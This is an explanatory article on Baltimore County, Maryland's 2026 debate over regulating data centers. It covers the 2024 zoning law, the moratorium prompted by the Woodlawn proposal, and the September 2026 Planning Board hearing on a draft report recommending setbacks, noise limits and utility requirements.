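# The September 2026 public hearing on data centers in Baltimore County, Maryland

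## What was the September 2026 hearing about?

On Thursday, September 3, 2026, the Baltimore County Planning Board held a public hearing in Towson, Maryland, on how the county should regulate data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. The board took comments on a 51-page draft report of recommended rules that county staff had presented in July. More people came than the room could hold. Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site relaying a report by the public radio station WYPR, described a crowd opposed to large data centers in the county and about three dozen protesters outside the board's office beforehand. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents speak out against data centers at public hearing* (2026) also describes a packed room and a hostile crowd.

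The people who testified before the board were arguing about rules for data centers that nobody had yet formally proposed. The BayNet (2026), a Maryland news site, reported that no developer had applied to build one anywhere in the county when the elected County Council paused data center permits in February. That includes the company behind the best-known proposal, a 150-megawatt data center on the site of a vacant Social Security complex in Woodlawn, on the county's west side.

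Baltimore County surrounds most of the city of Baltimore but does not include it. The two have separate governments, and the county seat is Towson.

### Data centers, small and very large

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data. The computers, called servers, run day and night and give off enough heat that the operator has to cool them.

Data centers vary widely in size. At the small end, a single business owns and runs an "enterprise" data center for itself, often in a server room or even a network closet. In a "colocated" center, a landlord supplies the space, power, cooling and security, and one or more businesses rent room for their equipment. Hyperscale data centers are far bigger and often part of a campus. They typically belong to companies such as Amazon, Google or Meta, although commercial developers build them too. *What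 to know about data centers in Maryland* (2026), a guide from the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, says many of these campuses can need as much electricity and water as a small town.

Developers and officials usually describe a data center's size in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. Total use over time is measured in megawatt-hours, so a site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. According to The Banner, a single hyperscale facility can hold 5,000 or more servers in about 100,000 square feet and draw about 100 megawatts, enough for at least 40,000 homes. At that ratio, the Woodlawn proposal running at full power would use as much electricity as at least 60,000 homes.

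Baltimore County already has data centers, but none on that scale. In January 2026 The Banner counted two, both small enterprise sites, in Nottingham and Owings Mills, using listings from the tracking site Data Center Map. Area Development's *Expedient Plans Owings Mills, Maryland Data Center* (2013) describes data center operator Expedient's plans for a site in Owings Mills with 9,000 square feet of computer-room floor and two diesel backup generators with 3 megawatts of capacity. Backup capacity is only a rough guide to a building's ordinary power use, but the Woodlawn figure is fifty times as large, and no plausible correction would account for that difference.

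Hyperscale centers are also uncommon in the rest of Maryland. The Banner reported in July 2026 that the state had 47 hyperscale and colocated facilities, about 39 of them operating and the others under construction or in planning. Frederick County, northwest of Baltimore, had the main hyperscale cluster, with three finished buildings and four under construction. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia has more than 250 working data centers, the largest concentration in the world. Marylanders tend to have Loudoun in mind when they argue about what could come next.

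### Who decides what

The Planning Board's role in this dispute was to advise, since it cannot make zoning laws or issue building permits. According to *Planning Board*, a page on the Baltimore County Government website, the board advises the County Council, the county executive and the county's administrative law judges on land use. The county executive appoints eight of its 15 members, a narrow majority, and seven council members appoint one each. The council confirms all 15. Under the board's usual rules, each speaker at a hearing gets two minutes, and people can send written comments instead.

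The County Council makes the county's laws, including its zoning laws. It had seven members at the time of the hearing and was due to grow to nine in December 2026, after the November election. The council had asked the board for the study and would receive its recommendations, but did not have to follow them. A recommendation binds a developer only if the council passes a bill that includes it.

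The county executive heads the departments that carry out those laws, including the one that reviews building plans and issues permits. The county was also electing a new executive. Three of the seven council members, Pat Young, Julian Jones and Izzy Patoka, had given up their seats to run, and by July Jones was the Democratic nominee.

Under the draft, an administrative law judge would review each data center planned for an "overburdened" or "underserved" community. "Overburdened" is the official label for places with high pollution and health burdens, and "underserved" is the label for places where many residents are poor, belong to minority groups or speak limited English. Administrative law judges are county hearing officers who take evidence and rule on individual zoning and development cases. They had no part in the September hearing.

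Residents had two minutes each to testify, several steps before anyone would consider a particular site. The board still had to vote on the report and forward its recommendations to the council, which would then decide whether to make them law. Only then could a developer apply under the new rules, and county staff, or in some places a judge, would consider the proposed site.

The issue came before a county advisory board because Maryland's counties still largely decide which land data centers may occupy. Wala Blegay, a council member in neighboring Prince George's County who sponsored a pause there, told The BayNet that local governments were having to write restrictions "in a vacuum" because the state and federal governments had not. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, has courted data centers but has said developers must involve communities.

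### The zoning terms in the draft

A county uses zoning to divide its land into districts and list what owners may build in each. Much of the argument in Towson depended on a few zoning terms.

An owner who can build something *by right* does not need a case-by-case decision on whether it belongs in that zone, but must still get permits and meet the county's building standards. Prince George's County opened most of its zoning districts to data centers by right in 2020, so projects in those districts did not need a public hearing. The BayNet reported that a developer there later won approval for a $5 billion data center complex on a former mall site in Landover before most of the neighbors had heard of it. The Baltimore County report proposed ending by-right approval for data centers.

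A *setback* is the minimum distance between a building and something else, such as a lot line, a street or a neighboring use. The drafters proposed a setback of 750 feet between data centers and homes, according to The Banner (2026). A circle with a radius of 750 feet covers about 40 acres, so a single house could rule out data centers on an area nearly as big as the 42-acre Woodlawn site.

The *Urban-Rural Demarcation Line* (URDL) is the county's boundary between the area with public water and sewer service and the rural area without it. Under the draft, data centers would have to stay inside the line, mostly on industrial land. Houses are also closest together there, so the setback would further limit where developers could build. The amount of land left would depend on both rules together.

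A *moratorium* is a temporary legal pause, here on accepting applications and issuing permits for data centers. In 2026, Harford County, northeast of Baltimore County, became the first county in Maryland to ban data centers outright, while several others chose pauses. Baltimore County's pause was unusual because its end date was tied to the Planning Board's report. According to *Maryland Moratoria*, an online dataset of these measures, the pause was to end on January 1, 2027, or 90 days after the board submitted the report, whichever came first. A report submitted on the October 1 deadline would have ended the pause on December 30, and one submitted on September 17, the day of the board's scheduled vote, would have ended it on December 16. Finishing early would therefore have shortened the protection that many people at the hearing wanted to keep.

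### The main dates

The outline below draws mainly on reporting by The BayNet and The Banner.

- **August 2024:** The County Council passes a zoning law that opens parts of the county to data centers.
- **December 2025:** About 100 residents turn out against the Woodlawn proposal at a community meeting.
- **February 2, 2026:** The council votes unanimously to pause data center permits and orders a study.
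- **May 21, 2026:** The Planning Board holds a public input meeting before the draft report comes out.
- **July 16, 2026:** County staff present the 51-page draft report to the board.
- **September 3, 2026:** The board holds its public hearing on the draft.
- **September 17, 2026:** Scheduled date for the board's vote on the report.
- **September 22, 2026:** The council extends the pause by one year.
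- **October 1, 2026:** Deadline for the board's report to reach the council.

The May and September meetings are easy to confuse because residents packed both, protesters rallied outside both, and CBS News called each one a public hearing. In May, though, there was no draft to discuss. The council had passed a law ordering the board to study data centers, and *Communities First, Not Big Tech*, by CCAN Action Fund, a climate campaign group that opposes the projects, describes the May session as the only input meeting held under that law. More than 50 people spoke, in person or online. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, reported that the debate centered on the Woodlawn proposal. Not everyone was opposed. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents weigh in on potential data centers at public hearing* quotes a supporter who wanted the county to enjoy the benefits if it was going to bear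 the costs anyway.

The September hearing gave residents a chance to comment on specific proposed rules. In July, about 50 people filled the hearing room for the staff presentation, but the board took no public comment. WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations* includes two reactions from that July day. Reed Cahill, a resident, saw "encouraging signs" in the draft. Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP, a civil rights organization, called it a great start but wanted more research and asked the county to look at sites outside minority communities.

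The hearing took place seven weeks later, largely because the board normally meets on the first and third Thursdays of the month and takes August off. That left two weeks from the testimony to the scheduled vote and four weeks to the October 1 deadline.

Just before the hearing, council member David Marks and some colleagues proposed extending the pause to December 2027, WMAR-2 News reported. Marks said the public needed more opportunity to comment. The council passed a one-year extension on the night of September 22, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026). The extension allowed the existing council to leave the Planning Board's recommendations to the nine members who would take office in December.

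## What did the county's 2024 zoning law allow?

On August 5, 2024, the Baltimore County Council voted 6-1, with Izzy Patoka opposed, to allow data centers by right on some land on the county's east and west sides. The law, Bill 54-24, also opened land to battery storage, which was its original purpose. It had not been repealed by the time of the September 2026 hearing.

### A bill about batteries

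In the summer of 2024, the county was partway through a two-year effort to buy a former power plant site in Middle River, on the east side, and turn it into a public park. According to The Banner, council member David Marks proposed a zoning change as part of the negotiations. It let the landowners keep about 30 acres for a battery storage facility, which stores electricity for later use. Marks's bill also covered data centers, which some people then saw as a good way to bring in business.

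Marks now calls the data center language unnecessary and says the aim was to preserve open space. "No one was thinking about data centers," Marks told The Banner. That can't be quite right, because the bill was titled "Data Centers and Energy Storage Devices," and the county auditor's summary, in Baltimore County Council's *Notes to the Agenda* (2024), defines a data center before it covers batteries. Council members had that summary for a work session on July 9, nearly four weeks before the vote. They could hardly have missed the words, though they may have given little thought to how big a data center could be.

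Pat Young, who voted for the bill, said in a January 2026 debate that members in 2024 had not pictured data centers' effects on infrastructure, water and power, The Banner reported.

Julian Jones gave a different reason for voting yes. Council members customarily defer to the colleague whose district a zoning matter affects, and Jones said this custom had influenced the vote. Deferring makes sense for 30 acres in Middle River, but the final law was no longer a local matter that one member could be expected to judge for everyone else. The auditor listed Bill 54-24 as affecting all council districts, and the final law reached as far as Woodlawn, on the other side of Baltimore city from the power plant.

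### Which land qualified

The law defines a data center broadly, as any building or group of buildings housing computer systems, storage equipment and related infrastructure that an organization uses to handle "large amounts of data." It sets no threshold in megawatts, floor area or number of servers. The zoning code therefore treated a modest colocated center and a hyperscale campus as the same use, and an owner entitled to build one was entitled to build the other, as long as it met the rules on height and placement.

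Land had to meet two conditions. It had to be in a listed zone, and it had to be in the right part of the county. The zones were these:

| Zone | Full name | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| R.C. 5 | Resource Conservation 5 | Rural land where the county allows scattered housing |
| M.R. | Manufacturing, Restricted | Industry under strict controls |
| M.L.R. | Manufacturing, Light, Restricted | Light industry under tighter controls than in M.L. |
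| M.L. | Manufacturing, Light | Light industry, including warehouses |
| M.H. | Manufacturing, Heavy | Heavy industry |
| B.M. | Business, Major | Larger commercial areas; data centers allowed only on certain tracts |

Four of the six are manufacturing zones, which aren't always far from where people live. The bills that Baltimore County Council lists as adopted in 2026 include one on housing for the elderly in the M.L.R. and M.L. zones and another on schools in the B.M. zone. R.C. 5 is the odd one out in the table because it is a zone for country houses. Another 2026 bill dealt with riding stables there.

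Second, a site had to lie east of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road. The law therefore covered two separate areas, one on each side of Baltimore.

Neither the boundary nor the B.M. zone appears in the auditor's July 8 summary or in the later edition of Baltimore County Council's *Notes to the Agenda* (2024), issued on July 25 for the final vote. The council most likely added the boundary and the B.M. tracts by amendment in the last 11 days before it voted. If so, the bill that members discussed at their July work sessions would have opened the listed zones across the whole county, the amendment excluded most of it, and people in the two remaining areas had very little time to notice that only they were affected.

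### The building standards

Bill 54-24 set loose building standards for data centers. A data center had to stand at least 10 feet from any lot line or street line, though the distance could be smaller where buildings on adjoining lots connected and the neighboring owner agreed. The bill required no minimum distance between data centers. The main structure could be up to 60 feet tall, about the height of a five-story building.

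The enacted law set no limit on lot coverage, the share of a lot that buildings may occupy. A 10-foot setback alone leaves more than 96 percent of a square 30-acre lot available for building, though landscaping, parking and environmental rules would reduce that share. The 2026 draft's setback from homes is 750 feet.

The other standards were mostly routine:

- The owner had to plant a landscaped buffer around the part of the building used as a data center, except where vegetation already grew or planting would conflict with other rules, such as those protecting wetlands.
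- The site needed one parking space for each employee on the largest shift.
- Signs had to follow the rules for heavy manufacturing zones.
- The law had a noise provision.
- Data centers could go in the Chesapeake Bay Critical Area, the strip of land along tidal water where Maryland puts extra limits on development.

The Baltimore County Council's summary of these standards does not cover electricity demand, water use or backup generators, which later became some of the main objections to data centers. Battery sites had to cover at least 30 acres and be within half a mile of a transmission line, but data centers had no minimum lot size or maximum distance from the grid.

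Those details make more sense if the standards were written with Middle River in mind. Thirty acres is about what the landowners there were going to keep, and a rule allowing construction in the Critical Area suits a waterfront power plant. Data centers were in the same bill, so they got much the same rules as batteries.

Under the enacted text, however, the special standards applied only in the R.C. 5 zone. In the manufacturing zones and on the B.M. tracts, a data center had to follow the ordinary rules of its zone, such as those for height and distance from the lot line. The auditor's July summaries describe the special standards without that restriction and add that they would override any conflicting zoning rule. A reader relying on those summaries would think that the 10-foot setback applied everywhere.

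The law was backward in applying the council's most permissive custom rules to the one listed zone meant for rural housing. Those rules almost certainly did not apply to the best-known proposal, in Woodlawn, because that site is a former office complex in a built-up suburb. The 10-foot setback is therefore probably the wrong rule to cite for Woodlawn. If the zone of a site like Woodlawn was on the list, the law allowed a data center there by right.

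### Why the boundary looked unfair

At the December 2025 community meeting about Woodlawn, some residents objected to both the project and the boundary. According to The Banner, they complained that the two roads confined data centers to lower-income, minority and environmentally overburdened parts of the county.

They are mostly right, judging by a map. Pulaski Highway leaves Baltimore to the northeast, and the land between it and the Chesapeake Bay includes Dundalk, Essex, Middle River and the old steelmaking peninsula of Sparrows Point. Liberty Road leaves the city to the northwest, with Woodlawn, Catonsville, Arbutus and Lansdowne to its south. Most of the rest of the county lies between the two roads, including Pikesville, Towson, Hunt Valley, and the farms and horse country that run up to the Pennsylvania line. The law allowed no data centers in this middle section, which has much of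 the county's wealth and nearly all of its northern countryside.

The fit is imperfect, because the law covered Catonsville, which is fairly prosperous, and its boundary along Liberty Road split Randallstown, a mostly Black suburb. The two areas also differ. Dundalk and Essex are largely working-class and have an industrial past, while the charge about race applies most directly to the west side, where The Banner describes the Woodlawn site's surroundings as majority-minority.

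The boundary excluded industrial land outside the county's southeast and southwest. Owings Mills, for example, is north of Liberty Road and has land in the M.L. zone, as the title of a 2026 bill on the Baltimore County Council's list confirms. That land would have qualified under the July version of the bill, but the enacted law excluded it solely because it was north of the road. The boundary could be defended on the grounds that data centers belong on industrial land and the county's industrial land is in the southeast and southwest, and Sparrows Point gives that argument some support. But the boundary was not needed for that purpose, because the zone list already restricted data centers mostly to industrial land.

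Nottingham, west of Pulaski Highway, is also outside the boundary, so the 2024 law would not have allowed a new data center in either place that already had one.

None of this proves that the council chose the roads because of who lived near them. The battery site explains why the council included the east side, but neither a power plant in Middle River nor Marks's explanation about open space explains why it included Liberty Road. Residents on the west side had no public reason that explained why the rule singled out their area.

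### The repeal that did not happen

In January 2026, Marks, the law's sponsor, and Patoka, its only opponent, introduced Bill 9-26 to remove data centers from the 2024 law, a plan Marks had described beforehand. The bill's full title ended with "Partial Repeal and Clarification." The council scheduled a final vote for February 17, according to The Banner.

The council did not repeal the law, though some press accounts have since treated the repeal as done. Baltimore County Council's list of legislation puts Bill 9-26 under "Withdrawn Legislation" and gives no date or reason. Repeal may have come to seem less urgent because the council had passed the pause on permits, Bill 3-26, two weeks before the scheduled vote.

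Repeal also might not have protected anyone. The Banner reported that it would have left the county with no zoning rules on where data centers could go. Many zoning codes prohibit any use they do not list, and if the county's code were read that way, repeal would have amounted to a ban. But a developer could argue that a data center is a kind of office, warehouse or utility building, and so falls under a use the code does list. The county's history gives that argument some support, since Expedient was planning its Owings Mills data center in 2013, eleven years before the council defined the term. A repeal without a clear prohibition could have moved the dispute from the council to a hearing officer or a court.

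### If the pause ended without new rules

With Bill 9-26 withdrawn, the 2024 law would apply again when the pause ended, unless the council replaced it first. On the Baltimore County Council's list of bills adopted in 2025 and 2026, only Bill 3-26 and Bill 79-26 mention data centers in their titles. Bill 79-26 extended the pause, and both bills suspended the 2024 permissions without removing them. Another bill could have changed the permissions without mentioning data centers in its title. But The Banner reported in July 2026 that the draft report called for ending by-right approvals, which would make little sense if the council had already ended them.

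An owner of land in one of the listed zones, east of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road, could file plans for a data center of any size. The law covers concept plans (a developer's early outline of a project) filed after September 1, 2024, along with applications for planned unit developments and requests for certain exemptions. Because the law allows data centers by right, county staff could hold the developer only to the building code, environmental rules and the standards of the zone.

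The Woodlawn site is south of Liberty Road, so it meets the location test, though its developer would be starting from the beginning.

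## Why did the council pause data center permits?

The County Council paused data center permits on February 2, 2026, two months after Woodlawn residents met in a school auditorium to oppose a 150-megawatt data center in their community. Council members who had voted for the 2024 zoning law said they needed time to learn about an industry they had misjudged.

### What the landowner wanted to build

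The site, at 1500 Woodlawn Drive, is an office complex that the federal Social Security Administration used to lease. More than 10,000 employees once worked there each day, according to *Woodlawn Data Center, Baltimore, MD*, a profile by Nature Forward, a conservation group critical of the project. Many switched to remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic and stayed remote, and the agency ended its lease in November 2023.

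That left the owner, a limited partnership called Security Land and Development, with a very large empty building. By late 2025 the partnership wanted to replace it with a data center complex on 42 acres. The plan also included buying a local Rodeway Inn and donating five acres to the power utility BGE for a new substation, according to *New data center could be coming to Woodlawn area in Baltimore County*, a report by the Baltimore radio station WCBM. State Senator Charles Sydnor, who represents the area, said work could start as early as June or July 2026.

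A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from transmission lines so that customers can use it. The offer of land for a new one suggests that the existing equipment could not supply the project. As far as anyone has reported, the offer covered only the land, and it's unclear who would have paid to build the substation.

Little of the plan was firm. A county spokesperson told WCBM that the county had received applications for a demolition permit in April and June 2025, but no development plans. Nature Forward says an application was filed earlier, in December 2023, and approved in March 2024. It also counts 16 permits for plumbing and other work at the address. An earlier permit may have lapsed, which would explain the different dates. The Banner reported that nobody had requested any permits for the site before the council's vote, which seems to be true of the data center but not of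 the demolition.

The project also had no operator to run the data center or fill it with computers. Security Land's partners have never built data centers, according to Nature Forward, which suspects that they planned to get the approvals and then sell the land at a higher price to a company that would build. Lerner Enterprises, which owns the Landover mall site in Prince George's County, had done that with a property in Gainesville, Virginia. Nature Forward is guessing about the Woodlawn project, but Security Land was looking for a partner. In late January 2026, its lawyer, Christopher Mudd, told the council that it was nearing an agreement with a data center operator to back the project.

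The proposal was hard to judge without an operator. A data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling system, and its noise and exhaust depend partly on its backup generators. An operator normally has a large say in both, so the landowner may not have been able to answer the questions neighbors most wanted to ask.

### The meeting at Woodlawn High School

Sydnor and two state delegates, Sheila Ruth and Aletheia McCaskill, held a public meeting about the project at Woodlawn High School on December 3, 2025. About 100 residents came to oppose it, some in "NO DATA CENTERS" shirts. Security Land sent nobody, according to WMAR 2 News' *Controversial proposed data center up for debate in Woodlawn*. Questions went instead to a panel that included environmental groups, the state's advocate for utility customers and an electricians' union, none of which could speak for the project.

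Residents asked about water, air pollution, noise, electricity and home values. Many also doubted the promises of jobs and tax revenue. One resident, Kevin Godfrey, who grew up in Northern Virginia, told WMAR 2 News that what data centers had done there was "not a very good thing." The union's business manager, Mike McHale, supported the project. He thought it would be great for the economy and offered a "loose guess" that about 1,000 people would work on its construction.

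Ruth tried to reassure the audience that the project did not seem very far along, so residents still had a chance to influence it, and that any company that wanted to take water would need a water appropriation permit from the state.

Both points offered less protection than they seemed to. If the 2024 law allowed the project by right, the county would have had few grounds to refuse it, even if residents objected. An appropriation permit is for drawing water from a river, a reservoir or the ground. The Banner notes in its guide that data centers get most of their cooling water from local drinking water supplies. A company buying water from the public system in a built-up suburb might not need its own permit.

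Later that month, the area's state legislators publicly opposed the project. In a statement that Glover (2025) published in *Woodlawn Says “No” to Data Centers*, they argued that the potential harm to Woodlawn outweighed the benefits. They said the community was already overburdened and underserved, and that a data center would not suit a place undergoing revitalization. They also wanted data centers kept off farmland, forest, open space and the Chesapeake Bay Critical Area, where the 2024 law had expressly allowed them.

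State legislators have no vote on county zoning, so they called on the county to stop all data center construction until it had an official plan. They said they had been talking with Pat Young, the council member for Woodlawn, and expected an announcement soon. Young introduced Bill 3-26 on January 5, 2026.

### Why the council was ready to agree

Young voted for the 2024 law and later told The BayNet (2026), "I was thinking, like, a 1990s data center. How big could it be?"

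The Social Security Administration ran a data center on its Woodlawn campus from 1980 until about 2010, according to Nature Forward. It was much like a typical 1990s data center, and a 2010 agency plan listed its electricity use as 5 megawatts. The new proposal was for thirty times as much. Someone who remembered the old center could have voted for the 2024 law in good faith without realizing that it allowed data centers so much larger.

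Residents were also already fighting the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a proposed 67-mile transmission line that could cross county farmland and is partly meant to serve data centers in the region. In WCBM's *Baltimore County Councilman proposes data center bill amid state regulation efforts*, Young argued that Maryland already had a power crisis and that the county should not put the burden of new demand on ordinary households.

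The council had models to follow. Prince George's County had paused data center approvals in September 2025 while a task force studied the centers. At the end of 2025, state lawmakers overrode Governor Moore's veto of a bill ordering a statewide study.

Young's bill needed five of the council's seven votes. Marks and Patoka co-sponsored it early on, and all six of Young's colleagues had signed on by the day of the vote. No applications were pending, so the council could vote for a pause without stopping a project already under review. Opposing the pause would also have been unlikely to win votes in Woodlawn for the three members running for county executive.

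### What Bill 3-26 suspended

The Baltimore County Council's *Pending Legislation* lists Bill 3-26 as "Zoning Regulations – Data Center Study," but the bill also had an immediate effect on development. According to *Maryland Moratoria*, it stopped county agencies from accepting or approving development plans, zoning petitions, permits or any other requests for data center approval. If the ban had covered only permits, a developer could have worked through the earlier stages during the pause and sought permits as soon as it ended.

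The suspension was retroactive to January 5, the day Young introduced the bill. Otherwise a developer could have filed plans during the four weeks before the vote and argued that the pause did not apply to those plans. This was a realistic worry because Mudd had told the council in late January that a deal was close.

Young's original bill would have stopped permits until January 1, 2027, even if the Planning Board finished its study earlier. The version that passed kept January 1 as the latest possible end date but also tied the pause to the study, The Banner reported. The pause would continue for up to 90 days after the board reported, which gave the council time to turn the board's advice into law. It could last no more than 333 days from the vote, though people often called it a one-year moratorium.

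### The questions for the Planning Board

The council gave the board until October 1 to answer a long list of questions. Howard County Council (2026), in a fiscal analysis that describes what nearby counties were doing, summarizes the study as covering the environment, the economy, public health and public utilities. The board had to report on:

- how much electricity and public water data centers use on average, and how they compare with other permitted uses of similar size;
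- tax revenue, property values, economic benefits and employment density, which is the number of jobs for a given amount of land or floor space;
- where data centers should go, and what zoning and permitting rules should apply to them;
- how developers should notify nearby communities;
- whether data centers should qualify for county grants, loans or tax credits;
- whether the county should require labor agreements.

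The board could also recommend a ban, according to *Maryland Moratoria*, so its study was broader than a search for the best setback. Residents who wanted no data centers at all were asking for something the council had allowed the board to recommend.

Several of the economic topics appear to have been added late. Early accounts of the bill describe a study of electricity, water, siting, zoning and permits, and do not mention property values, employment density or labor agreements. The additions addressed concerns on both sides, as homeowners had asked about property values at the Woodlawn meeting, while business groups and unions were making their case on revenue and jobs.

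Comparing data centers with other uses of similar size was probably the most useful assignment on the list. Much of the land in question was already open to warehouses and factories, so if the county kept data centers off a site, something else with its own traffic, noise and water use could go there. A data center's water use is hard to judge without an estimate of what the alternative would use.

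The bill also required the board to hold a public hearing on its findings. The board held that hearing in Towson on September 3, seven months after the council ordered it.

### The argument over how long to wait

No council member voted against a pause, but people disagreed about how long it should last. Mudd, the Maryland Tech Council, trade organizations and labor unions asked for a shorter one. The Tech Council, a trade association, set up the Data Center Alliance of Maryland to promote the industry. Opponents of a long pause warned that it could drive away development that might bring jobs and tax revenue.

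This argument has some merit, because an operator that has not yet signed a deal can take its money to another county. Even supporters of regulation thought companies did this. Blegay, the Prince George's County council member, complained to The BayNet that businesses were "just shopping jurisdiction to jurisdiction" for the terms they wanted. Security Land, the Woodlawn landowner, also had an empty building and hoped to begin work that summer, so a delay would hurt it immediately.

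The risk of losing projects to neighboring counties shrank during the year, however, as those counties restricted data centers too. By late August, Anne Arundel, Prince George's and Montgomery counties had approved pauses of more than a year, Frederick County had stopped taking new proposals, and Harford County had banned data centers. Developers could still go to Virginia or Pennsylvania, but a pause would no longer put Baltimore County at much of a disadvantage within Maryland.

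On the night of the vote, Patoka, who had cast the only vote against the 2024 law, offered an amendment to end the pause on August 30. Patoka said the council should push itself and its departments to move as quickly as they could, in order to "add stimulus right here in Baltimore County." The amendment failed 5-2, and the council then passed the bill unanimously.

Young argued for the longer pause on the grounds that the county should get the rules right before it let anyone build. "This isn't about shutting down construction in perpetuity," Young told The Banner in January, calling the bill a way to start a conversation. After the vote, Young said the pause would give the county's planners a chance to make recommendations. That is a reasonable answer to the demand for no pause, but a less complete one to Patoka, who also wanted a study and thought the county could finish it sooner.

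Timing is a better argument against the amendment, which would have ended the pause on August 30, a month before the board's report was due. The hearing was not held until September 3, so developers could have filed under the 2024 law while residents were still commenting on its replacement. A tighter deadline might have hurried the board, as Patoka hoped. But the bill already ended the pause sooner if the board finished early, and a study delivered on June 1 would have ended it on August 30 without the amendment. The board was still gathering public comments on May 21 and had no draft to show until July.

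### What happened to the Woodlawn project

The moratorium ruled out a summer start, and in August 2026 The Banner described a project in Baltimore County as "on ice" because of it. The article does not name the project, but it is almost certainly Woodlawn, which appears to be the only specific site in the county publicly proposed for a large data center. The council's September vote to extend the moratorium keeps the project on hold for another year.

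It is hard to know whether Woodlawn lost its operator because of the delay. Mudd never publicly named the company in the talks, and an agreement that was "near" in January might have fallen through anyway. Security Land can still wait for the new rules, but the site would be difficult to develop under the July draft. Nature Forward reports that the census tract near the site meets the state's definitions of both an overburdened and an underserved community, so an administrative law judge would have to review the project even if it were far enough from the nearest homes.

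## What rules did the draft report propose?

The July 2026 draft would allow data centers in Baltimore County, mostly on industrial land and at least 750 feet from homes. It would end the by-right approval that the 2024 law granted and require developers to show that the power and water systems could support their projects.

### Who wrote it

The council assigned the study to the Planning Board, but the board did not write the draft. The Banner credits a county task force and WMAR-2 News credits county staff, who are almost certainly the same people. *Baltimore County's Interdepartmental Meetings on Data Centers*, in the local newsletter thejoyofptap, describes an interdepartmental working group that invited guest presenters to explain the data center industry, which is known for non-disclosure agreements.

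One guest, Mike Turner, vice chair of the Board of Supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, said Loudoun never should have allowed data centers by right. The zoning administrator there had decided to treat them much like office buildings, so developers could put them wherever office parks were allowed, without a vote by the supervisors or public notice. Loudoun ended by-right approval in 2025. Baltimore County's main dispute was over an old office complex, so Loudoun's experience must have sounded familiar.

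Another presenter, Faith Klareich, had served on Frederick County's data center workgroup and written two dissents from its final report. Much of the material the Baltimore County group received came from Loudoun, and Klareich told thejoyofptap that copying another county's policies has limits. She said a county should first work out what each area will need, such as a hospital, and then decide where data centers fit.

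The board could still change the draft after the September hearing. According to Baltimore County Government, the board amended two earlier reports, on electric vehicle chargers and short-term rentals, before approving them in November 2023. It voted on the charger report six weeks after the hearing and on the rentals report two weeks after, the same interval it planned for the data center report.

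### Where data centers could go

The draft report recommended limiting data centers primarily to industrial areas and prohibiting them on agricultural land, outside the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line (URDL) and within 750 feet of homes, according to The Banner.

The ban on agricultural land would change little by itself, because the only rural zone on the 2024 list, R.C. 5, is meant for scattered houses. The URDL rule would do more, because nearly all R.C. 5 land should lie outside the line. The word "primarily" is harder to interpret, but it may allow some commercial land, such as the B.M. tracts that the 2024 law included.

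It is also unclear whether the drafters wanted to keep the old boundary along Pulaski Highway and Liberty Road. If the URDL replaced it, industrial land in places like Owings Mills would open to data centers for the first time since 2024. If both boundaries applied, data centers could still be built only in the two areas whose residents had complained of being singled out.

The 750-foot setback would probably exclude more suburban land than any other rule in the draft. A square lot with homes along all four sides would have to be 1,500 feet across for even its center to be far enough from them. To fit a one-story building of 100,000 square feet, the size The Banner gives for a typical hyperscale facility, the lot would have to be about 76 acres, and the Woodlawn site is 42. The rule therefore favors large industrial tracts with few neighbors, most obviously the former steelmaking land at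 Sparrows Point.

How the county measured the distance would matter almost as much as the distance itself. Measuring from the data center building to the nearest house would let a developer put parking, landscaping and storm-water ponds in the gap. Measuring between lot lines would disqualify a whole property if any part of it came within 750 feet of a residential lot. The county would also have to decide whether outdoor generators and cooling equipment counted as part of the building, and whether an owner could ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule on a particular lot.

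WMAR-2 News adds that the drafters wanted to keep data centers away from schools, parks and day cares, but gives no distance. In the newsletter interview, Klareich recommended at least 1,500 to 2,000 feet from schools, hospitals, day cares and housing for older people because of noise. A circle with a 2,000-foot radius covers nearly 290 acres, about seven times the area of one with a 750-foot radius. If there are enough schools and day cares inside the URDL, a setback that large could come close to a de facto ban.

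### Who would approve them

In overburdened and underserved communities, an administrative law judge would review each project case by case. The draft would end by-right approval throughout the county, but The Banner mentions the judge only for those communities, so it is unclear how projects elsewhere would be reviewed. County staff might decide on them. If staff could only check a plan against a list of standards, the process would be close to by-right approval with tougher standards.

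The judge's review might also protect neighbors less than it appears to. The county already has special exceptions, in which a judge decides whether a use that the zoning code allows conditionally belongs on a particular site. Maryland courts presume that such a use suits its zone, so a judge can refuse it only if it would cause harm at that site beyond what it would ordinarily cause elsewhere in the zone.

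If the draft report refers to this procedure, residents opposing a data center would need evidence that it would do unusual harm at its proposed site. Showing that data centers in general are noisy or use a lot of power would not be enough. Heavy existing pollution might help residents make their case, which is a good reason to require the review in overburdened communities. The council could also write a stricter test into the law.

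### What developers would have to do

**Utility capacity.** Developers would have to show that utilities could serve the project, which would fill a large gap in the 2024 law. The county would need to specify what counted as proof. The rule would be weaker if the county accepted a letter from BGE saying it could eventually supply the site than if it required a finished substation.

The draft report also proposed that developers minimize water use. Neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News reports a cap in gallons. Without one, the rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could always argue that a system uses as little water as is practical.

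The water rule could also make the electricity rule harder to meet. Klareich told thejoyofptap that closed-loop cooling, which recirculates fluid through sealed pipes, can cut the water a center has to add by 75 to 90 percent but raise its total energy use by 10 to 15 percent. A 150-megawatt project could need another 15 to 22 megawatts.

The draft report recommends a noise limit of 55 decibels. WMAR-2 News cites the draft's figure of 105 decibels for backup generators at hyperscale centers, which is louder than a motorcycle. Every 10 decibels added means ten times the sound energy, so the generator figure represents 100,000 times as much energy as the limit. No ordinary generator could meet a 55-decibel limit measured right beside it, so the limit presumably applies at a property line or a neighbor's home. The final rule would need to specify where noise is measured and whether the limit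 covers generator tests and power failures.

Klareich said that even a clear noise limit on one site, such as a hypothetical 60 decibels, would not cap the total noise in a neighborhood, because people living nearby would also hear traffic and other sounds.

Developers would have to sign agreements with the county setting out how they would reduce environmental harm. For community benefits, the draft report recommended only that the county explore requiring contracts under which developers could contribute to things like climate resilience funds and job training, WMAR-2 News reported.

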